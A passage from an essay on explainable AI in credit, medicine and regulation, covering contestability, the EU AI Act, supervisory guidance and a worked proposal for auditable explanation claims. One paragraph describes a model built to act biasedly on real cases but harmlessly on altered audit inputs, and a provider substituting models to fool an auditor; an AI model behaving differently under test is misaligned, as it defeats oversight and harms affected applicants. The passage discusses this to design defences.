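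The second kind is *wrong data*. Suppose the invented lender has recorded insufficient income for an applicant whose payslips show otherwise. With the right value, the score is 1 × 1 = 1 instead of 0, and the lender should approve the loan. It could refuse only by disputing the payslips or doubting its own model. This evidence is the easiest of the three to check, because the applicant knows the facts and a single run of the model shows the corrected score. To use it, the applicant needs to see the recorded data and find out what the model would do with the corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *what-if access*, in which the person chooses a limited set of inputs and receives the model's output for each.

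The third kind, *overruling evidence*, consists of facts that the model does not use. A student accused of cheating because of a software result can show earlier drafts and handwritten notes. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the estimates with and without it are the best possible. A loan officer's judgement of a job contract is not the best possible estimate, so extra evidence may sometimes mislead. In practice, the applicant has to persuade the lender, because the lender has no model that includes the new fact.

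Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to all this. The right to give one's point of view could cover new evidence, and the right to an explanation could cover what-if access and the disagreement between models. The CJEU's suggestion about variations in the data is close to a single what-if answer, but neither judgment lets people choose the inputs or requires a lender to train extra models. Meeting these demands could be expensive and could reveal confidential information about the model. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether an organisation should automate a decision if it can't support a real challenge to it.

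### Letting applicants ask their own questions

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals for contesting decisions because they show people which facts were decisive. This works well at the hypothetical lender. If an applicant reads "with sufficient income, you would have received the loan" and knows that their income is sufficient, they have found the error in the lender's records.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, see the appeal of this view. Counterfactuals are easy to produce for any kind of model, and most people can follow them, since children between about five and twelve learn to reason about what might have been. Huang and Grote also use a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues, under which information makes a decision contestable if it is a sufficient basis for *demanding* that the organisation revoke the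 decision.

Even by this standard, they are pessimistic about counterfactuals as lenders now use them. A counterfactual is an inefficient way to find an error in the data or the computation. The wrong record was easy to spot with two inputs, but with twenty, the counterfactual might include only savings and length of employment when the error is in the payment history. Developers must show that a model is reliable overall, but the affected person has to find the mistake.

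Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals they choose. Someone who suspects that their postcode counted against them could enter a different one and see whether the decision changes. They could also test the reason given in the lender's letter, for example by entering a higher income if the stated reason was low income. None of the laws described above clearly lets affected people do this.

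Under the proposal, applicants who pooled their answers could reconstruct part of the model, which is one reason to restrict the number of questions. A dishonest lender could also answer using a different model from the one it used for the decision, unless it had to supply a cryptographic proof with each answer.

### Justifying the decision instead

Górski doubts that technical explanations are the right thing to offer consumers. When researchers showed lawyers the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP, the lawyers were unsure what to make of it. Górski argues that even source code, weights and training data would not give an applicant knowledge they could act on, and that lenders who provide them may comply with the law only formally.

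The alternative is a *justification*, which sets out the facts and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and argues from them to the decision. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give reasons based on the law, not a record of brain activity, and they can appeal if those reasons are bad. A judge who consults an expert can't just report that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should meet the same standard.

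A loan applicant could check much of a bank's justification for a refusal without access to the model. If the bank writes that its rules require two years in a job and that the applicant has worked in theirs for eighteen months, the applicant can dispute the number of months, the existence of the rule or its fairness. A supervisor can check whether the bank applies the rule to everyone. Such a justification may be more useful for an individual refusal than any SHAP value, and the applicant could win the case without anyone finding out what the model did.

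However, a justification can be sound and still conceal the real cause. Suppose the bank's model penalises applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and staff then look for a rule that each refused applicant broke. Every letter would be correct, and the discrimination would show only if someone noticed that the bank regularly approves applicants from other neighbourhoods who break the same rules. Górski mentions a related American case in which courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, because the decision also had a separate rationale. A defendant can challenge such a rationale but can't learn from it how much the score influenced the judge.

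Górski's comparison with judges also supports the bank less than it seems to. A judge is meant to be independent of both sides and gives reasons in public, and the decision can be appealed to another court. A bank writes its justification in its own interest and, under Article 18(8), conducts the first review. The bank's letter would be more credible if the bank also had to rerun the model without the stated reason, for example with two years in the job instead of eighteen months, and report whether the decision changed.

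## What supervisors ask explanations to show

Regulators in several countries now expect banks, insurers and makers of AI systems to explain outputs to the people who use or oversee the systems. They rarely ask for evidence that the explanations are correct, although a supervisor, unlike most refused applicants, can order a bank to rerun its model.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for a deployer, such as a bank that buys a credit model, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must give the level of accuracy against which the provider has tested and validated the system. For explanations, the instructions need only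 describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

The provider therefore has to test the system's accuracy but not its explanations. A supervisor could still rely on the requirement that the instructions be "correct". If, according to the instructions, the system displays the main reasons for each score, but it displays others, the instructions are wrong. But the supervisor would have to discover this without test results from the provider.

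The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee an AI system be able "to correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) lists both among the article's key requirements. If a loan officer's screen gives income as the reason for a refusal when the model relied on arrears, the officer will misinterpret the output, however well trained they are. Article 14 therefore seems to imply that any explanation the overseer depends on must be faithful, but it doesn't specify how to establish this.

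Both articles apply to stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, the law will presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding duties. If the standards require only documentation, providers could qualify for this presumption without testing an explanation.

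Much also depends on who assesses the system. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes. In one, an accredited outside organisation, called a notified body, examines the system. In the other, the provider certifies its own compliance, as is usual for credit scoring.

### A principle of accuracy without a threshold

The clearest demand for true explanations comes from a non-binding document, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) wrote for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement institute. They propose four principles: an explainable system should give reasons, its audience should understand them, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced its output, and the system should operate only under the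 conditions it was designed for. They call the third principle *explanation accuracy* and include it because a system could satisfy the first two with a false explanation.

They distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the system's decisions, but set no minimum for explanations because researchers were still developing ways to measure their accuracy. The methods they review include deleting important pixels, retraining the model and randomising its layers, and later work has found problems with all three. They also accept that a simple explanation for some audiences may leave out details. That is sensible, but without a stated tolerance it is harder to tell when an explanation has failed.

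### Banks and insurers

Banks have long had procedures, known as *model risk management*, for controlling the harm that wrong or misused models can do. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed guidance on these procedures from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the guidance did not mention explainability, but it expected senior managers to understand the models and independent staff to judge whether they were conceptually sound, which is hard to do with a model nobody can explain. Banks must also apply the rules more strictly to riskier models, and complexity raises the risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark that explainability therefore matters most for the complex models that lack it.

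They list the weaknesses of current explanation methods, including the lack of a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. They still suggest that supervisors could let banks use a model that falls somewhat short of explainability standards if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would have to test the stability of the model's outputs, monitor them, strengthen human oversight and install automatic cut-offs for extreme conditions. If the model determines how much capital the bank must hold, supervisors could limit how far it lowers that requirement.

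These safeguards could prevent large losses even if nobody understood the model, but they would not show that its explanations were true, because a model with perfectly stable outputs can come with a false explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also recommend using several explanation methods together, but a bank that does this needs a rule for cases where the methods disagree. One of their examples, from an international body of insurance supervisors, is the explanation "Your premium was influenced primarily by your driving history (40% impact)". It looks precise, but the customer can't work out from it what the premium would be with a clean driving record, so no particular premium would show it to be false.

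American supervisors have since eased their demands. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as an option that may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theoretical construction. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance, but the agencies can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

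On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, withdrew its handbook on model risk, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited that handbook as an example of guidance on assessing whether a model's explainability was appropriate to its use. The agencies announced that they would request information on banks' use of AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

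Canada is moving the other way. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated banks and insurers. Each institution must set explainability requirements, which may vary with a model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. People independent of the developers then review the model, which may include confirming that its outputs are "appropriately explainable". OSFI added much of this after institutions asked for more guidance, according to the letter published with the guideline.

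The Canadian guideline doesn't define "appropriately", and a reviewer could take it to mean that staff find the explanations clear. The guideline also lets an institution approve a model with known weaknesses if it adds other controls or justifies the decision. Still, it already calls for independent reviewers, performance thresholds and a new review when a model changes. A bank could add a test of explanations to these procedures.

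### Medical software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain software that makes recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. If the software does not explain its recommendations well enough for that review, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

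The condition gives makers a strong reason to explain their software, but it does not require them to test whether the stated basis produced the recommendation. A doctor might check the cited guideline and laboratory values, find them convincing, and never learn that the software had relied on something else. In 2024, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles saying that makers of devices that use machine learning should communicate the device's logic "when available".

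| Instrument | Who explains, and to whom | What counts as adequate | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider to deployer and overseers | They can interpret the output correctly and use it appropriately | The provider or a notified body, then public authorities | Corrective measures and penalties |
| NIST principles | Developer to the intended audience | The explanation is understandable and correctly reflects the process | Nobody in particular | Nothing, because they are voluntary |
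| Proposals in *Managing explanations* | Bank or insurer to supervisors and customers | It meets a standard set for the use, or performance and safeguards make up for the gap | Validators and supervisors | Restrictions on the model, or its withdrawal |
| US bank guidance | Developers to the bank's validators and users | The bank decides | Validators and bank examiners | No criticism for departing from the guidance alone |
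| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Developers to reviewers, users and others concerned | Outputs are "appropriately explainable" for the intended use | Independent reviewers, under OSFI's supervision | Limits, extra controls or refusal of approval |
| US law on clinical software | Software maker to health professional | The professional can independently review the basis | FDA | The FDA can regulate the software as a device |

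Only the NIST principles expressly require an explanation of an output to be correct, and they have no legal force. The rules on individual refusals are stricter on this point, since American lenders must give applicants accurate reasons. A bank could therefore be legally required to give accurate reasons while its supervisor never asks how it knows they are accurate.

### Matching explanation methods to the Act

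Researchers have tried to work out which explanation methods would meet the AI Act's requirements. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues point out that it isn't settled whether the Act requires explainable AI (XAI) methods at all. They argue for using them anyway and propose choosing a method based on what the system is for and who will read the explanation. These determine which of six qualities are needed, though faithfulness is necessary in every case.

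In one of their examples, a school is considering software that watches students for signs of cheating. Because the software is for surveillance, its explanations should be easy for lay people to understand. The school also wants to check decisions against its own experience, so the explanations should be robust and "verifiable", which here means that someone can compare them with expert knowledge. That comparison helps people judge whether the software's reasons are good, but it doesn't test faithfulness.

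Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, went further and calculated scores. They chose ten methods that at least 10 of 30 recent surveys had discussed, and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one using the published literature. A legal expert on the team determined which properties each article of the Act requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, and less strictly required ones 0.75 or 0.5.

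For Articles 13 and 14, SHAP gets 5 for not naming inputs that have no influence, 5 for not missing inputs that do, and 3 for completeness. The weights are 0.75, 1 and 0.75. After dividing each rating by 5, its score for faithfulness is

(0.75 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.88.

Both of its robustness ratings are 4, which gives 0.80. The average of 0.88 and 0.80 is 0.84, the highest score of the ten methods. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build if-then rules, comes second with 0.70. Partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes with one input, come third with 0.65.

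The ranking stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but it is much more sensitive to the ratings. If SHAP had been rated 2 on the first two properties, as LIME was, instead of 5, its score would fall to 0.63, below RuleSHAP and partial dependence plots. A lower rating could be justified, because SHAP can assign zero to an input that decides the case.

Sovrano and colleagues state that their scores don't prove compliance. Their legal analysis may be more useful. They conclude that faithfulness and robustness are the minimum requirements under every provision they studied. If courts agree, an unfaithful explanation would breach the Act even though no article mentions faithfulness. But a general score for SHAP can't show that a particular bank's explanations are faithful.

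Hummel and colleagues started instead from a real system, which hospital staff use to decide which patients can leave intensive care when beds run short. It predicts, among other things, how much longer each patient will need to stay. The team included a former appeals court judge and engineers from the company developing the system. They found that the Act mainly regulates the relationship between provider and deployer, and covers much less about the clinicians who use the predictions or how those clinicians deal with patients. They think specialists in explanation could represent users' needs here, but stress that XAI can't meet all the Act's obligations. A clinician would need to know whether an explanation of a predicted stay holds for a particular patient, and a document from the provider to the hospital may not show that.

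### What a requirement for testable explanations would contain

Supervisors could also require explanations to be testable, without prescribing an explanation method. The requirement would cover what the provider claims, what the claim predicts, how someone will test the prediction, which result counts as failure, what access the tester gets, and what happens if the claim fails. For example, the provider of a credit model might tell a bank that an applicant's postcode plays no part in the score.

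| Part of the requirement | For the postcode claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | Changing the postcode on an application, and nothing else on it, never changes the score |
| Prediction | Any real application will get exactly the same score with another applicant's postcode |
| Test | An auditor draws 3,000 past applications at random, gives each the postcode of another randomly chosen applicant, and reruns the system |
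| Threshold, set beforehand | One changed score refutes the claim |
| Access | The auditor selects the applications from the bank's records and can run the system that the bank actually uses |
| Consequence of failure | The provider withdraws the claim, and the bank suspends the model until someone has corrected and retested it, then reviews refusals that a different postcode would have changed |

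The provider's original wording, "plays no part", is too vague for this purpose because it is as ambiguous as an importance score of zero. The claim in the table is only that the postcode does not affect the score. It covers the whole system because software often uses a postcode to look up other facts, such as local house prices. If the auditor changed the postcode but kept the old house prices, the test could miss the postcode's main effect.

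The auditor should compare scores rather than decisions, because a postcode can change a score without changing the decision. Suppose the model penalises postcodes where 1% of applicants live. About 2% of postcode swaps will then move an application into or out of those areas and change its score. If one in twenty of these changes also reverses the decision, decisions will change in 0.1% of swaps. The auditor would need about 3,000 swaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed decision, but only about 150 for the same chance of seeing a changed score.

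No finite sample of swaps can prove that a swap never changes the score. If none of 3,000 swaps changes it, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 would. An auditor who can also inspect the code may be able to get stronger evidence by confirming that neither the postcode nor anything derived from it enters the calculation.

Some providers will admit that the postcode occasionally matters, and might claim only that randomly swapping it changes fewer than 0.5% of decisions. The threshold then has to allow for chance. If the true rate were exactly 0.5%, the auditor would expect 15 changed decisions in 3,000 and would see eight or fewer only about 4% of the time. The requirement could therefore accept the claim if no more than eight decisions change. It should also specify beforehand what happens after a result such as 12, which supports the claim too weakly for a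 pass but doesn't refute it. The supervisor might order a larger sample.

Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a model makes biased decisions on real cases but harmless ones on the slightly altered cases that methods such as LIME use. A dishonest provider could try the same thing when an auditor swaps postcodes to test a model. The auditor can make this harder by using complete, realistic test applications and mixing them with ordinary ones. Rerunning some past applications unchanged should reproduce the recorded scores, which helps to show that the provider has not substituted another model. It also shows whether scores vary from run to run, in which case "exactly the same score" would be the wrong prediction.

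The supervisor should also choose some of the claims that providers must make. Otherwise, a provider could offer a long list of true but unimportant claims, such as that an applicant's shoe size doesn't affect the decision. For a credit model, supervisors would probably want claims about gender, age, postcode and the reasons given most often in refusal letters. Each new version of the model would need to be tested again.

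A bank can run a credit model 3,000 times at little cost, and if it has kept its past applications, it has most of the material it needs for the tests. Equivalent tests would be much harder to write for a hospital system, where changing one value in a record may produce a patient who could not exist, or for a language model, where the same fact can appear in many forms. Supervisors could start with simple claims about models that use tables of data.

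### What a passed test would leave unproved

Even if the postcode claim is true, applicants from one area may fare much worse because of where they live. Suppose another invented lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two districts and knows only whether they own their home. (A real model would use more information.)

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 700 | 300 |
| Tenants | 300 | 700 |
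| Share who would repay, among owners and tenants alike | 95% | 85% |

Within each district, owning a home makes no difference to repayment. But most owners live in the North, so 92% of all owners would repay, compared with 88% of all tenants. A model trained without postcodes will therefore predict a higher chance of repayment for owners. If the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, it will approve every owner and refuse every tenant.

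This model passes the postcode test because postcode is not one of its inputs, but it approves 70% of applicants in the North and 30% in the South. It refuses northern tenants, 95% of whom would repay, and approves southern owners, only 85% of whom would. Home ownership helps predict repayment here only because it indicates where people live. The provider's claim is true, but a supervisor who took it to mean that location had no influence would be wrong.

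The supervisor would need different tests to find this out. It could compare approval rates by district, which would show the gap of 40 percentage points but not its cause. It could also check how well the other inputs predict the postcode, which would show that ownership alone identifies the right district 70% of the time. Ownership could therefore be standing in for the district, but it may also help predict repayment in its own right. To check that, the supervisor would have to compare how often owners and tenants in the same district repaid. A lender normally has repayment data only for people it approved, and this lender approved no tenants.

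If owners did repay more reliably within each district, the lender would have a better reason to use home ownership, but southern applicants could still get fewer loans. Whether that difference is lawful or fair depends on discrimination law and on what society expects of lenders, so testing the postcode claim can't settle it. The test also can't detect what people do outside the system. The bank's staff might advertise loans only in the North or examine southern applications more harshly after the model has scored them, and swapping the postcode would still not change the score.

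## The argument that risk governance needs testable explanations

Testing explanations takes time and requires providers to give outsiders some access to their models, so supervisors need a good reason to demand it. The main argument for demanding it has four premises.

1. Governing the risks of AI in high-stakes uses requires explanations.
2. An explanation serves there as evidence.
3. Something that could not have turned out wrong is not evidence.
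4. The people who rely on explanations cannot test many of those they now receive.

If all four claims are true, many present explanations can't serve the purposes that laws and institutions assign to them. They may also do harm by falsely assuring people that someone understands a system.

### Validation without explanation

The strongest objection to premise 1 comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't know for certain why lithium steadies people's moods. They prescribed both because they had good evidence that patients got better. Theories about why a treatment works have sometimes been a worse guide than evidence of its results. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved the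 theory wrong. On this view, an opaque model that has done well in careful trials is no more unusual than many treatments doctors already use, and a hospital that rejects it for a less accurate model that people can understand may be putting patients at risk.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and recommended rigorous validation instead. One of the paper's reasons, according to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), is that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case and fall back on intuition.

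Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, extend the case to finance and criminal justice. They sort AI systems by whether their outputs are reliable and whether people can understand them. A reliable but opaque diagnostic tool can be worth using, whereas an understandable but unreliable one may win trust it doesn't deserve. Validation also gives regulators a benchmark for systems nobody can explain. But they also want developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable, and they warn that validation "must not become a justification for perpetuating opacity".

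### A proven remedy that stopped working

Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to show the value of explanations, and it is a good reply to the argument from aspirin. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, and in the 1790s the British navy began giving sailors a daily ration. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century for no apparent reason. Some suppliers had boiled the juice to preserve it or stored it in copper, and the navy had replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, all of which reduced the vitamin C. Nobody knew that vitamin C mattered until researchers identified it in the early 1930s. The discovery explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic vitamin.

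Lind's trial validated lemons, not boiled juice or limes, so the example does not show that the trial was wrong. A new trial of either could have exposed the problem without any theory. But the navy had no way of knowing that boiling the juice mattered more than changing the shape of the bottle. With a good explanation, people can tell which changes call for a new trial.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a model looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays but has really learned only to recognise images from a portable machine, which staff take to patients who are too ill to move. (The numbers here are invented.) At the first hospital, 20% of patients have pneumonia, and staff use the portable machine for 80% of these patients and 10% of the others. The model is then right about

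0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 88%

of patients. A second hospital, with the same share of pneumonia patients, uses the portable machine for everyone. The model finds pneumonia in all of them and is right about only 20%. More validation at the first hospital would keep giving a figure of about 88%, but anyone who knew what the model relied on could have predicted the collapse. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe sepsis prediction models that had similarly learned to detect patterns in hospital workflow instead of the illness.

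The comparison with scurvy has limits. Vitamin C explains why a remedy works in the body, while an explanation of the X-ray model covers only the model. Here that is enough to predict the failure. Software is also much easier to retest than a ship's provisions. The second hospital could run the model on a few hundred of its own past X-rays before using it, and would find the problem without having an explanation for it.

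Retesting is harder where the right answers arrive late or never. A lender may wait years to learn who repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have done so. In other cases, validation can confirm predictions that are dangerous to act on. A team led by the computer scientist Rich Caruana found that models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. This was correct, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Checking the predictions against past deaths would have confirmed them. But if a hospital had used the ratings to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died. A trial of the new admission policy might have revealed the danger, but only by harming patients. People who could read the model's rules saw it beforehand.

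Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They think thorough validation should be the default and that explanations can make it more efficient. Clinical trials are slow and expensive and often fail, so it helps if explanations let developers discard a medically implausible model before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues also doubt the comparison between AI and drugs. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate radiography machines, because someone has to recognise when a complex device is going wrong.

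Premise 1 is therefore too broad. Cinà and colleagues themselves suggest that software that speeds up the reconstruction of medical images might not need explaining. Explanations matter more when someone has to judge whether a validation result will hold under new conditions, find the cause of a failure, or answer a person who disputes a decision. A refused loan applicant can't tell from an average accuracy of 95% whether their own case is among the 5% the system got wrong.

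### Explanations with other uses

Premise 2 also has exceptions. A developer can use an explanation, such as LIME's list of words like "Posting", as a hint about a bug even if it has only a one in three chance of being right. If the developer tests the hint before changing anything, a wrong one wastes only some time. Afroogh and colleagues want to stop giving users post hoc explanations but would keep the same tools for developers.

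Explanations can also help people reason about a decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors gain a better working understanding of a system and justify decisions they make with it. This is plausible when a doctor treats the explanation as a suggestion and checks it against the patient's record. However, a doctor who sees a bright area on a heatmap and writes in the record that the system detected a tumour there is using the heatmap as evidence.

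*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four functions of giving reasons in law. Giving reasons makes decision-makers more careful, helps people contest decisions, shows respect for the people involved as autonomous agents, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. The paper argues that explaining AI outputs to the people affected largely fails to serve the first three functions. For example, having to defend a ruling may make a judge think harder, but having to produce an explanation doesn't make a model more careful. The explanations can still strengthen authority, which is dangerous because a fluent explanation can lead people to accept a bad decision.

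Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring explanations may have some effect on designers and deployers, but expect it to be small. This underestimates the effect on the people who choose the model. A lender that must give specific reasons for every refusal may decide against a model whose refusals it can't explain.

Their second function supports premise 2. If a letter gives arrears as the reason for a refusal, the applicant may spend months paying them off or gathering proof that there were none. This work is wasted if the arrears did not affect the model's output, so the applicant is relying on the letter as evidence of what the model did. A bank that justifies the refusal under its own lending rules makes no such claim about the model. Premise 2 therefore holds when someone uses an explanation to settle a question about the system, but not for every use of explanations.

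### What makes a statement evidence

Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that a lender's model uses applicants' postcodes, and the lender explains that it does not. How much this should reassure the supervisor depends on how likely the lender would be to give the same explanation if the model did use them. The probabilities below are invented, and each row assumes that the explanation or test result is certain if the model does not use postcodes.

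| What the supervisor has | Probability of this if the model uses postcodes | Probability that the model uses postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation the lender would give in any case | 100% | 30% |
| An explanation from a lender that risks a fine for a false one | 50% | 18% |
| A passed test by an independent auditor | 5% | 2% |

The last figure comes from Bayes' theorem:

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.015 / 0.715 ≈ 2%.

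Premise 3 describes the first row, where the explanation is worthless as evidence, but many untested explanations are more like the second row. The threat of a fine, or a provider's good record, makes a false explanation less likely, which gives the explanation some weight as evidence. Premise 3 should therefore treat evidence as a matter of degree.

There is also a gap between premises 3 and 4, because premise 3 is about whether an explanation could have turned out wrong, while premise 4 is about who can find out. A patient can't test a diagnosis of diabetes, but it is still good evidence, because a laboratory measured their blood sugar and would have reported a normal level if it had found one. Similarly, a loan applicant who reads the auditor's report in the example can lower their estimate to about 2%, provided they have good reason to believe the report. People who rely on an explanation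 therefore don't need to be able to test it themselves. Someone else can test it, if that person has enough access to find an error and no interest in hiding it.

Premise 4 is well supported as a claim about what people can do for themselves. Applicants usually can't run the model, random samples may contain too few similar cases, and the same SHAP values can fit models that would respond in opposite ways if an applicant got a raise. But to close the gap in the argument, the premise must also state that nobody independent has tested the explanations on these people's behalf. Nobody seems to have counted, but this is probably true of most explanations today, since the law rarely requires such tests.

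### Models that people can read

Developers could avoid much of the problem by using models that need no separate explanation. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged them to do so for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argued that a post hoc explanation is wrong in some cases unless it matches the opaque model completely, in which case it could replace the model. Afroogh and colleagues repeat one of Rudin's examples, in which a method gave almost identical explanations for why a picture of a dog might be a husky and why it might be a flute.

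Cinà and colleagues respond to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate by arguing that simple models can do well if developers prepare the inputs carefully. They cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as the scoring systems doctors already use, and another simple model that predicted reoffending very accurately. However, both models use records in which each input has a clear meaning. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would not help anyone. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, add that researchers still struggle to extract small, highly accurate decision trees from opaque models.

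Boris Babic and colleagues, quoted by the health journalist Dave Pearson, think a less accurate but readable model may sometimes be worth having as "the price we pay for procedural fairness". Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, want policymakers to distinguish clearly between readable models and post hoc explanations, especially in high-risk uses. They have a commercial interest in this distinction because they run a company that develops its own technique for explainable models.

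People can also misread a readable model. Suppose a lender publishes this formula, with both amounts in units of £10,000:

score = 60 − 2 × total debt + 2 × mortgage

The total debt includes the mortgage, so a larger mortgage doesn't change the score. If an applicant borrows another £50,000 to buy a house, the second term lowers the score by 10 points and the third raises it by 10. Every £10,000 of other debt lowers the score by two points. A reader might instead conclude that a larger mortgage improves the score, but that reading is also testable, and simple arithmetic shows that it is false.

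Readable models therefore make explanations easier to test, but they don't make testing unnecessary. An applicant can't use the formula if the lender keeps it secret, and even a published formula may differ from the software the lender actually runs. A readable model is a strong answer to premise 4 only when the lender publishes it and someone confirms that the lender uses it.

### Blaming the wrong party

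Accountability is another reason to test explanations. Longo and colleagues point out that if an explanation of a mistake is wrong, people may blame someone who had nothing to do with it. They want clear criteria for when an explanation counts as false, partly because without them nobody can hold practitioners accountable for the accuracy of the explanations they supply.

Afroogh and colleagues mention a poor explanation that made a criminal justice model appear to depend on race, when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. The model might still have been unfair, but its developers would have faced the wrong accusation and might have made the wrong repair. A false explanation can also protect a guilty party. Longo and colleagues describe how an employer could systematically discriminate against job applicants undetected by giving each one a barely plausible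 reason.

Testing can prevent some of these mistakes, but a test that is too narrow can create new ones. The invented lender's model multiplies income by payment record. Suppose an applicant has sufficient income and no arrears, but their employer understated their salary and a credit agency wrongly reported arrears. Both inputs are then 0 when they should be 1.

| Records corrected | Score | Decision |
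|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 × 0 = 0 | Refuse |
| Income only | 1 × 0 = 0 | Refuse |
| Arrears only | 0 × 1 = 0 | Refuse |
| Both | 1 × 1 = 1 | Approve |

The employer and the agency can each truthfully claim that correcting its own error alone would not have changed the decision. But the two errors together caused the refusal, so an investigator who tested one correction at a time would wrongly clear both parties.

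Even a complete account of the cause may not settle who is responsible. The lender may have had a duty to check the records before using them, or the model may have followed an unlawful rule. In some cases the law can assign liability without an account of the cause. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel suggest strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm a system does even if no one proves they were at fault. This could compensate victims quickly and give developers a reason to test their systems. But it would not identify what needs repair, and it would be a poor basis for dismissing an employee or prosecuting someone.

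### False assurance

The last part of the argument is that untestable explanations can do harm. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI governance could become a "box-ticking" exercise in which legal thresholds replace scientific standards. Regulators treat explainability as something companies only need to implement, though researchers haven't yet solved it. Companies buy a product that generates explanations and become too confident that their systems work as intended. Citizens then trust those systems because the law requires explanations and the companies provide them.

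In their review of the market, Chung and colleagues found a well-funded start-up that advertised "in-depth explainability" for image models. Its technical documentation showed that the product used LIME, and they think the company should have stated LIME's limitations prominently. They also tested LIME on an image of a handwritten 3, adding slight random noise in three different ways. The network still recognised all three images with high confidence. LIME's explanations of them differed substantially, but a client who saw only one explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

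Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. The opaque model still makes the decision, and people who read the explanation only think they understand it better.

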